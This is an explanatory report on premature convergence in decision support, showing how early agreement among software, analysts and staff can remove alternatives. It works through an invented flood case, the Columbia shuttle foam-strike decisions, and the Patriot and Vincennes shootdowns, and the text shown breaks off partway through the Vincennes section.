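# Premature convergence in decision-support systems: how early agreement among analytics, automation and staff removes alternatives

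## What premature convergence is and when agreement counts as evidence

Premature convergence means settling on one option before anyone has generated or examined its serious rivals, even though there was enough time and information to do so. It is mainly a risk where one person formally decides and others prepare the decision. A military commander or an emergency manager rarely starts from raw evidence. The staff who gather information, write assessments and prepare options have already worked on it, and increasingly so have decision-support systems, software that sorts, scores, summarises or recommends for the decision-maker. If staff and software settle early on the same answer, the decision-maker may approve it without learning what else was possible.

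In an invented case, a flooded river has cut off a town of four thousand people. At noon, the emergency manager in the nearest city checks a dashboard that marks the northern road green and the southern road amber. A route recommender ranks a lorry convoy by the northern road first, with a score of 87 out of 100. The one-page staff summary proposes the same, and she signs it. She does not know that all three rest on one road survey from six that morning. The dashboard displays the survey, the recommender takes it as input, and the duty officer read the dashboard and the recommendation before writing the summary. The water rose again at nine, and nobody has inspected the northern bridge since.

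### Where an option can vanish

A decision like this one has roughly five stages, though people can return to earlier ones. Someone frames the question, and then people gather evidence, generate options, compare them and approve one. An option can drop out at any stage, and the earlier it drops out, the less trace it leaves.

The morning's task order read "get supplies into the town", which ruled out bringing the people to the supplies. Nobody considered evacuation, so no file contains a reason against it, and a reviewer who checked every later step would find nothing wrong. A machine's output might also narrow a question at this stage. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) had 1,305 people play versions of Newcomb's paradox, in which a player chooses between one box and two, and the contents depend on an earlier prediction of that choice.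 AI predictions changed how the players reasoned about the actions open to them, and the effect remained detectable even when the predictions repeatedly failed. The analogy is loose, because those predictions concerned the players' own behaviour, while a road dashboard reports external conditions.

Evidence-gathering removed another option, a boat lift. The survey teams drove the roads but did not measure the current or ask who in the district owned flat-bottomed boats, so they had no data to support it. The recommender then generated options from a stored list of lorry routes, so it could not score a boat lift at all.

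The southern road remained an option for longer. It scored 71, but the duty officer left it out of the summary for lack of space. This loss is easier to repair than the others because anyone who opens the recommender's full output will find the southern road in second place. At approval, the manager can accept, refuse or ask for more, but asking takes time, and she can ask only about things that occur to her.

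In this report, option filtering means removing options upstream, before the decision-maker sees the matter. Such filtering is most of a staff's job. The district has hundreds of conceivable routes, and a manager who had to look at all of them would decide nothing. A missing option therefore proves little unless it was a serious one.

Software can make it harder to tell at which stage an option was dropped. *Authority Compression*, an opinion essay by the newsletter writer genxtechwriter, describes an older chain of command that ran from sensing through analysis and interpretation to decision and order, with a handoff at each step where someone could object. It claims that AI systems fuse several of these steps into a single output that shows a confidence figure but no alternative interpretation. The essay offers no cases or data, but its description fits the flood manager's position fairly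 well, because she cannot tell from a score of 87 whether boats were rejected on their merits or never considered.

### A test for "premature"

Every decision ends in convergence, so the definition depends on the word "premature". Three questions make it usable:

- Which rivals were plausible at the time, on information that people had or could readily get?
- Was there time to examine them before the decision had to take effect?
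- Would examining them have cost less than the error it was likely to prevent?

Early agreement was sound judgement if no alternative was plausible, if there was no time to check, or if the expected benefit of checking was too small to justify it.

The last question is the one that people skip, and decision theory gives it a precise form. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a piece of information as the largest cut in expected loss that a decision-maker could get by using it as well as possible. Let L₀ be the expected loss from the best choice made with no information, and L(S) the expected loss from the best choice made after seeing a signal S. The value of S is then

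v(S) = L₀ − L(S).

The value of a signal can never fall below zero, because a decision-maker can always ignore it. The only reason not to look again is therefore the resources it would use. For someone who already has information H, the relevant quantity is the marginal value of a further source A, v(A, H) − v(H), which is the value of both together minus the value of H alone. A second summary of the six o'clock survey has a marginal value of about zero, however well the officer writes it.

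Suppose that calling the bridge engineer and the boat club would take half an hour and settle whether the northern bridge is safe. Suppose also that if the bridge is unsafe, the convoy has to turn back and supplies arrive ten hours later than they would have by boat. The manager sees the same screen whether the chance of an unsafe bridge is one in five or one in fifty. At one in five, the calls save two hours on average (0.2 × 10) and take only half an hour, so signing without them is premature. At one in fifty, they save only twelve minutes on average, so the manager is right to send the lorries without calling.

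The test concerns what people could have known when they decided, so whether the bridge later collapses or holds does not settle whether the decision was premature. Investigators nearly always work backwards from a bad outcome, which makes rival options look more plausible than they did at the time. The test is also hard to apply at the framing stage, because nobody can assign a probability to an option that nobody has named. The best staff can do is probably to spend a few minutes listing rival options before deciding which deserve a proper examination.

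### Where the phrase comes from

Computer scientists were the first to use the phrase "premature convergence". An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good solution by scoring a population of candidates and recombining the better ones into a new generation. In a small population, a candidate only slightly better than the rest can spread its features within a few generations. Once nearly all the candidates look alike, recombining them produces nothing better than the parents, and the search stalls on an answer that may be mediocre. In 1975 Kenneth De Jong proposed that a feature has converged when 95 per cent of the population share the same value for it. Programmers often divide the population into groups that mix only occasionally, which preserves variety for longer. Even in this field, where every candidate is stored and scored, it is hard to tell whether convergence came too early, because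 the leading candidate may be the best one and the population is no longer varied enough to test that.

A related problem in medicine is premature closure, which means ceasing to consider reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 cases of error by internists, 33 of them fatal, and found that premature closure was the most common cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon. In the 93 cases where someone or something was at fault, the reviewers counted 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case, and many of them lay in procedures, teamwork and communication. The sample contained only errors, so it cannot show how often physicians stop early and are right. They presumably do so often, since PSNet's *Possible, Probable, Sure, Wrong* puts typical estimates of the overall rate of diagnostic error at 10 to 15 per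 cent.

Researchers had long inferred premature closure from its results. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it directly. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students twelve written cases, some with a conspicuous but misleading detail at the start, some with it at the end and some without it. In one case of liver cirrhosis, the patient had previously had an operation for prostate cancer, and students misled by this diagnosed a recurrence. Mean accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 without a misleading detail and 0.11 with one at the start. Students also read faster when the detail came at the start, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49, as though they had largely made up their minds.

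The result is suggestive, but the late misleading detail complicates it. That detail lowered accuracy to 0.17, which did not differ significantly from 0.11, yet those students read no faster than students who saw no misleading detail. A false lead can therefore do much of its damage even when no one closes early. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that faster reading might equally reflect a search for confirmation. They also acknowledge that they instructed the students to work quickly and told them that first impressions are often correct. They disagree with the common classification of premature closure as a cognitive bias. They argue that it results from a physician's confidence in an early, biased hypothesis, and that knowing what distinguishes similar diseases protects against it. For decision support, this would mean examining the source of the early confidence as well as whoever stopped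 searching.

The use of "premature convergence" for military command is recent and comes from commentary. *When Everything Agrees, Command Is Already Failing*, a short post by genxtechwriter, applies it to command posts where analytics, automation and staff synthesis agree early, so that alternatives disappear upstream and people start to treat the agreement itself as an instruction. The post gives no data. In military command, the term is not an established construct and has no agreed measure, and nobody can yet say how often premature convergence occurs. The term is useful only if it identifies something in documented cases that older terms miss.

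A staff and its software can also fail by disagreeing. *The Command Singularity*, by genxtechwriter, describes one model reporting high risk, another low confidence and a third no detection, which leaves the people who must combine these results confused. Modern War Institute's *Shared Understanding at Machine Speed* warns that teams can look at the same data and reach incompatible conclusions, and that AI can speed this up. Encouraging more dissent would not help a commander whose staff cannot agree on what they are looking at.

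### Automation bias, the triage trap and groupthink

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, including when contrary evidence is visible. Psychologists have studied it in simulators, and it is the usual explanation when a person makes a mistake by following a machine. It does not apply to the flood manager's case, because she had no contrary evidence and 87 may have been a reasonable score for the northern road among the lorry routes.

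Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, built an argument on this gap in *The Triage Trap* (2026). He uses the term for a pattern in which AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one by giving the system's recommendation too much weight. In the triage trap, the system presents one target after the competing hypotheses have been dropped earlier in the workflow, so the commander approves a target rather than choosing among several. Talbert treats the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as a case of automation bias, because the contrary cues were visible to them. He illustrates the triage trap with contested reporting on Lavender,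 an Israeli targeting system.

Training people to be sceptical of a recommendation helps somewhat when the alternatives are on the screen. It helps much less when they are not, because a commander who rejects the only target on offer still cannot choose one she has never seen. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require systems to show competing hypotheses for some decisions. He thinks the trap is fundamentally institutional, because an organisation that rewards throughput and treats deliberation as friction will end up with software that narrows choices.

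Talbert's evidence for this distinction is thin. His only first-hand case comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring hotel surveillance feeds for a role-player, who left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with his head lowered. The system had no template for this and ranked the feed below more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the man's uneven walk, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left the building. Talbert offers the case as an illustration, not as proof. The boundary is also less clear in practice, since he allows that alternatives may be present "only nominally". A target ranked two-hundredth on a list that nobody scrolls through is still on the list, but nobody will see it.

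Premature convergence overlaps with the triage trap but is not identical to it. It includes cases where a staff discards a good plan with no software involved. It excludes filtering that removes only hopeless candidates and cases where there is no time to spare. Talbert makes a similar exception for missile defence, where a machine may have to act faster than people can.

Groupthink is older than either term. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in the early 1970s to describe members of a close-knit group wanting unanimity so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He worked from histories of policy failures, including the Kennedy administration's planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. Members keep their doubts to themselves and take each other's silence for assent, so the group comes to believe in an agreement that several of them do not share. Groupthink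 produces premature convergence through loyalty and the wish to belong. Among the flood staff, however, the surveyor, the programmer of the recommender and the duty officer may never have met, and they converged because they all used the same survey. Inviting people to speak up helps when they are hiding doubts, but not when they sincerely agree because they have all relied on the same wrong information.

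Sometimes people agree because the answer is clear. Several analysts start from different evidence, examine the alternatives carefully and reach the same conclusion. A manager who then asks them for more options wastes their time, but this justified consensus can look the same to her as the flood case.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose three advisers answer a question with two possible answers, each equally likely beforehand. Each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and all three give the same answer. How likely is that answer to be right?

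If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and all three are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Since they agree, one of these two things has happened, and the chance that the shared answer is right is

0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.985,

or about 98 per cent. Put in terms of odds, each independent adviser multiplies the odds in favour of the answer by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), so that three of them take even odds to 64 to 1. If two of the advisers merely repeat the first, only one multiplication takes place. The odds are 4 to 1 and the chance stays at 80 per cent. In the first case the answer is wrong about one time in 65, in the second one time in five, and the manager hears the same three voices either way.

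Even a small chance of copying makes agreement considerably weaker evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that two of the advisers copied the first, and a nine-in-ten chance that all three worked alone. The chance that their shared answer is wrong is then about 5 per cent, roughly three times what it would be if all three had certainly worked alone.

Independent agreement means agreement between sources whose errors do not share a cause, such as the same data, model or earlier report. Separate names and offices are not enough, and neither is separate software, since different AI models can make the same mistakes.

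The same arithmetic gives a rough check on whether advisers with a track record are independent. Three independent advisers of this quality would all agree 52 per cent of the time (0.512 + 0.008), so the chance of their agreeing on ten questions in a row is about one in 700. A manager who sees such a run has reason to suspect either that the questions were easy or that her three sources are not independent.

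More agreement does not necessarily mean stronger evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. It also includes a 1 per cent chance that the police ran the line-up badly, for instance by surrounding the suspect with people who did not fit the description, so that 90 per cent of witnesses would pick him whether he was guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59 per cent with ten. A long unanimous run is a sign of a faulty line-up, because witnesses at a sound one would miss a guilty suspect about half the time. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand goes wrong in this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence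 than three. Gunn and colleagues cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin condemned him unanimously.

The fall depends on the assumption that the failed procedure carries no information. Gunn and colleagues use the example of testing the clay of a Roman pot to show that if a failed test still distinguishes slightly between the possibilities, certainty falls but eventually rises again as results accumulate. Real staffs probably fall between these cases. A duty officer who has read the recommender's output before writing will still catch some of its mistakes, so her agreement is evidence, though weaker than the agreement of a colleague who had not seen the output.

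People are not good at making this discount unaided. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports relied on one primary source as when they relied on several independent ones, even right after saying that independent sources were more believable. Later results are more mixed. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, citing either the same expert each time or a new one. Confidence rose in both groups over the first few posts, then levelled off for those who kept seeing the same expert and continued to rise for the others. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave a similar pattern. The participants were lay people rather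 than intelligence officers, but a decision-maker typically hears from only three or four sources, and in that range the participants did not distinguish repetition from corroboration.

Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake. She treats an AI recommendation as independent of her own information, although the two partly draw on the same evidence, and so she counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is small, the AI still helps her. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI leaves her worse off than she would be alone, even though its output contains information. When the overlap is large, it is always better for one of the two to decide alone than for her to decide with the AI's help. These results describe an idealised decision-maker who never learns to correct for the overlap, so they do not provide thresholds for a real command post.

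People may be able to learn to correct for it. In earlier work that Connor Desai and colleagues review, participants gave more weight to independent sources, but only when the experimenters strongly emphasised the independence. Staff can supply that emphasis through provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what people or software did to it. In the flood case, one line at the foot of the summary would have been enough: "Dashboard, route score and this page all use the 06:00 road survey; bridge not inspected since." The manager would then have known that she had only one source, which was six hours old, and could have decided whether to spend half an hour making telephone calls.

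## The Columbia shuttle, 2003: a damage model, a briefing and a settled view

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts on a sixteen-day research mission. About 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and spent a week estimating the damage. NASA's mission managers concluded that the damage would require, at worst, some tile repairs after landing. On 1 February the orbiter broke up during re-entry, and everyone aboard died.

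The days in between are unusually well documented. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces the e-mails, log entries and meeting transcripts in which people discussed the foam, and the Board drew on more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews. Senior managers had recorded their low level of concern within a day of the strike's discovery, before anyone had run a calculation.

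### What managers believed before the launch

NASA's design rules forbade the tank to shed debris, yet debris damaged the orbiter on every flight. Because the orbiters kept landing safely, engineers and managers gradually came to classify foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning maintenance between flights, rather than a danger to the vehicle.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a large piece broke off the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank joins the orbiter, and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA kept flying. Its headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent probability that the same area would not shed foam on the next flight. The Board showed that the office had left out three earlier losses and had counted the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. The Board itself counted seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 missions with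 usable pictures, or about 10 per cent. The seven included one on Columbia's last flight and two that NASA had missed.

Many of the managers who handled Columbia's foam strike had taken part in the decision to keep flying. To call this strike dangerous, they would have had to contradict a conclusion they had formally accepted less than three months earlier.

### From the strike to the re-entry

On Friday 17 January, photo analysts found the strike on film, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to seek military images of the wing in orbit. That afternoon Ralph Roe, who headed vehicle engineering for the shuttle programme, and Bill Reeves, of the contractor United Space Alliance, agreed that the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. One reason, recorded in a log entry, was the toughness of the wing's leading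 edge.

Boeing engineers worked through the weekend. On Sunday Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, e-mailed to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but he got no answer.

By Tuesday 21 January, NASA and contractor engineers had formed a Debris Assessment Team, co-chaired by Rocha. They agreed that they could not estimate the damage properly without knowing where the foam had hit, and Rocha e-mailed his engineering superiors to ask for images. A contractor's manager telephoned with a similar enquiry. The Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, first discussed the strike that morning. Its chair, Linda Ham, said that there was not much anyone could do about it. She was more interested in whether the reasons for flying after earlier foam losses had been good, since the next shuttle was due to launch in about a month. Later that morning she reread those reasons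 and called them "lousy" in an e-mail.

On Wednesday 22 January, Hale called a military representative, and US Strategic Command began looking for suitable telescopes and other sensors. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several senior colleagues, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and none of those she asked did.

Late on Thursday a flight director e-mailed Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The team did not present its results until seven the next morning, and the managers accepted them an hour later. On 31 January, at the managers' last meeting before the landing, the strike came up only when Page said that the crew's cameras and the films of the tank would be rushed to analysts after the flight.

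### What Crater could and could not calculate

The engineers' main tool was Crater, a formula that estimated how deep a piece of debris would dig into the heat-resistant tiles on the orbiter's underside:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole. L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and V is the part of its velocity directed straight into the tile. V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the tile's compressive strength and density. The powers of L and d add up to one, so doubling both the length and diameter of the debris doubles the predicted depth.

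Engineers had checked the formula by firing or dropping ice and foam at single tiles. The largest test piece was 3 cubic inches, slightly bigger than a golf ball. They tested nothing bigger because they did not believe anything bigger could hit the orbiter. The Board put Columbia's foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest test piece. The team's upper estimate during the flight was 640 times. The foam's speed and density were within the formula's validated range, but its diameter was about 6 inches and the limit was 2 inches.

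A Boeing engineer entered the estimates into Crater, which he had used only twice before. He had doubts about applying it to foam of this size but did not consult the more experienced analysts in California, whose office had just handed the work over to his. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. Taken literally, this meant hot gas could reach the aluminium airframe during re-entry.

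The team gave two reasons for discounting the result. In the tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made, so engineers regarded it as conservative. The formula also left out a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, which the team expected to stop the foam. Both points were true and reasonable, but the tests had used very small pieces of debris, and nobody had shown that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger. The Board wrote that the formula's precision was unknown outside the tested range.

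Once the engineers had decided that Crater exaggerated damage, its predictions could hardly alarm them. They would have taken a shallow hole as good news, and they dismissed a deep one as an exaggeration. They came to treat Crater as support for the reassuring view, even though it had predicted a deep hole.

The team assessed the wing's leading edge, which consists of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, in much the same way. It used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small ice projectiles, and the formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. Only one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting the panels, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that the panels would survive impacts at up to that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did a further analysis. In findings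 published by Spaceflight Now, the Board concluded that the foam critically damaged the leading edge and that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for assessing such damage.

### How the qualifications disappeared

At 7 a.m. on Friday 24 January, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering office that supported the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team concluded that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed that the analysis was uncertain. An hour later, McCormack summarised the briefing for Ham's team from memory, without the slides.

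| Stage | Conclusion | Qualifications that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7:00 | The analysis does not show a danger to the flight | Point of impact unknown; Crater used far outside its data; one scenario unfinished |
| McCormack's oral summary, 8:00 | No safety issue "yet" | Size, place and angle of impact uncertain; one scenario unfinished |
| Ham's restatement, minutes later | No issue for this mission, perhaps repairs afterwards | None |
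| Evaluation room log, 8:59 | There "appears" to be no safety issue | The word "appears" |
| Official minutes | No entry on the strike | None |

The warning about Crater's range was given at the first meeting but not repeated at the second. McCormack told the managers that Crater was the engineers' "official evaluation tool", which would have made the result sound better founded than it was. He did mention the other uncertainties, and Ham asked what he meant by significant tile damage. He answered that a whole tile might be missing. She asked whether that would be only a turnaround issue, and he said it would. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis.

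Some of the loss had occurred earlier, when the team prepared its slides. The Board judged that the slides were so badly constructed that they played down the main assumptions, and they covered mostly tiles and very little of the leading edge. The team had also considered including a slide asking for images but decided against it. This was a clear case of option filtering, because the managers then met to judge the damage without that proposal in front of them.

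Summarising is a normal part of staff work. In a press briefing transcript published by SpaceRef, one participant explained that specialist teams brief the evaluation room and that "the important things" then go to the managers. But someone reporting a result rarely sees a limitation of the method as important.

One qualification did reach management later. On 26 January Rocha wrote to McCormack that Ham probably believed the analysis was finished, when a case involving the landing-gear door was still open. McCormack corrected this at the next meeting. By then the engineers had finished that case too, using the same formula and reaching the same reassuring result.

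### One opinion heard several times

Ham, Roe and a third manager, Lambert Austin, all cited Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom they regarded as the expert on the heat shield. He told them that any damage would be a maintenance matter and that images were unnecessary. Because all three relied on him, their agreement added little evidence beyond his opinion. Schomburg was an expert on the tiles but, as the Board pointed out, not on the carbon panels, and nobody asked what his expertise covered.

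The Board later reconstructed the accident from five separate lines of evidence: aerodynamics, heating, sensor data, recovered debris and imagery. All five led to the same conclusion. This is much closer to independent agreement, because a mistake in reading the debris would not have produced a matching mistake in the sensor data.

### Who had to prove what

NASA normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but the Board found that during Columbia's mission managers required them to show that it was unsafe. The change mattered because the evidence was too poor to prove either. The team's statement that its analysis "did not show" a danger was enough to end the discussion under the reversed requirement. It would not have met the normal one, because the analysis did not show that the flight was safe either.

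The engineers who wanted images faced a circular requirement. A contractor's manager told Pam Madera, the team's co-chair, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". Roe's deputy advised waiting for the damage analysis before asking, but the analysis was uncertain because there were no images. When investigators later asked team members what "mandatory need" meant, most shrugged.

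Confusion over the requests made matters worse. The team believed that the managers had considered and refused its request, but the cancellation was partly a response to the earlier enquiries by Page and Hale. Rocha had also sent his e-mail through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, which led the shuttle programme's managers to see the request as a technical wish rather than an operational need. According to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), Ham said afterwards that she never received a formal request for images. That may well be true, but she had stopped the military's preparations without speaking to the people analysing the strike.

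Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other team members said they had feared ridicule. Their silence resembles groupthink, but it explains only part of what happened. On 27 January an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they accepted the conclusion that the flight was safe, and they all said yes. They still wanted the images to check the analysis, but the manager had asked only whether they agreed with it, so their answers did not reveal how much they wanted that check. Safety representatives, whose role was to object, also attended the meetings, but they went along with the analysis and so provided no protection.

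### The options nobody examined

NASA dropped four options without properly examining them: military images, a spacewalk inspection, a repair in orbit and a rescue by another shuttle. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if managers had learned of the damage early.

NASA's study assumed that managers requested images by the third day of the flight, that the images were inconclusive and that a spacewalk on the fifth day revealed the hole. It found that astronauts could easily have carried out such a spacewalk. By resting more, the crew could have made the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air last until 15 February.

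To repair the wing, astronauts would have packed a hole in its leading edge with scraps of metal and held them in place with a bag of frozen water. NASA could not verify that the repair would survive re-entry and rated it "high risk".

A rescue had a considerably better chance. NASA was already preparing the shuttle Atlantis for a launch on 1 March. By working three shifts around the clock, it could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, which would have left five days to reach Columbia. A crew of four would have flown alongside and brought the seven astronauts across in spacesuits. The Board called this plan challenging but feasible. It depended on preparation and countdown going without a fault, and it would have exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam.

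The plan also depended on managers establishing the damage beyond doubt before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, which was the day NASA cancelled the request for images. Page's request of 17 January was early enough, but pictures ordered on the morning of the 22nd might have come too late for Atlantis, although the five spare days in the schedule could perhaps have absorbed a short delay.

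### Would it have looked wrong at the time?

A fair test of the managers' decisions has to use what people knew in January 2003. The rescue study assumed that everybody knew about the hole, but the managers were not aware of one. Foam had hit the orbiters for two decades without destroying one, and the engineers closest to the problem had told the managers that they found no danger.

They had good reason to regard serious damage as plausible. On the morning of the cancellation, Ham asked whether one could say that foam was too light ever to endanger the orbiter. Austin's answer began with a capitalised "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. Schomburg expected only a shallow gouge this time, but he wrote that a large enough piece could burn a hole through the skin at 200 to 400 tile locations. In 1988, debris had knocked a tile off Atlantis, and Mission Control had the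 crew inspect the damage on the second day of the flight with a camera on the robotic arm. The mission's commander later said that a thick metal plate beneath the tile might have prevented a burn-through. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, which made outside images more valuable.

There was time to take images, at least in the first days. The stronger defence for not taking them is Ham's belief that nothing could be done. By Amin and colleagues' measure, an image that cannot change any decision has no value, so if Ham was right, she was also right to refuse the images. The team found no re-entry path that would substantially reduce the heating near the strike. But Rocha's e-mail of 21 January had listed other options to consider, and nobody studied a repair or a rescue. Managers had ruled out the remedies without examining them, so images seemed pointless, and without images nobody had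 a reason to study the remedies.

Images might not have saved the crew. NASA's study assumed that the first ones would be inconclusive. The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress about the refused offer of images, and Furniss's Flightglobal report on his testimony described their effect on the outcome as unknown. That uncertainty lowers the value of asking for images, but even a blurred picture could have led to a spacewalk.

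Asking the military for images of the wing would have taken little effort. But Ham worried that turning the orbiter to expose the wing would interrupt the science experiments, and managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough. Nobody in the mission's chain of command held the security clearance needed to know what the military's sensors could do. The Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA, Boeing or United Space Alliance had tried to find out how good the images would be or what they would cost.

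## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns: following the machine and overruling it

Air-defence crews have a few minutes, and sometimes only one, to reconsider a judgement, whereas NASA's managers had two weeks to reconsider theirs about the foam strike. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army units fired Patriot surface-to-air missiles at two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, after the Patriot system misclassified them. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards them, although the ship's radar recorded it climbing.

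The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns only partly fit the labels they have been given. The Patriot shootdowns are a standard example of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

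### A Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

A Patriot missile hit the Tornado as it returned to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, killing both crew. Patriot classifies an object by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

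One of the characteristics was the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. A ground station sends this coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

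The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They checked the track by IFF, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

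FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained, and The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The inquiry considered them fully trained but criticised the training itself. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats instead of false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. More training of that kind would probably have made them fire sooner.

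The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it looked. It had already helped to produce the missile symbol, so anyone who took the crew's own IFF check as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also have failed to reply. Suppose, using invented figures, that friendly aircraft make 1,000 approaches in a week, one in 200 has a broken transponder and a path that meets the missile criteria, and the enemy fires one anti-radiation missile. The crews will see six missile symbols, five of them for friendly aircraft. The inquiry called for much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq.

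The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed a pilot whom The Register identified as Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that the system misclassified his aircraft and that someone approved the firing, so a person had the final decision in this case too. In a review of Patriot's performance in the war, published in 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised the poor identification of friendly aircraft, the weak links between air-defence units and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software.

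The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and believed that a missile was coming at them, so it is hard to call their decision premature. The people who wrote the criteria, the rules of engagement and the training had much longer to ask what else might fit the profile. Kahn and colleagues similarly blame the organisation, rather than a bias in the operator, if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

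### What Aegis recorded

On 3 July 1988 Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with some 290 people aboard, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, firing at Iranian gunboats. It carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. The radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and about seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles destroyed it, killing everyone aboard.

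Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official record does not support this. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the system's data from the ship's tapes. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing steadily, reaching 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. It also showed the aircraft heading towards the ship, at about 380 knots in the last minutes. The only transponder code the system linked to the aircraft was 6760 in Mode III, which airliners use but Iranian military aircraft had also used.

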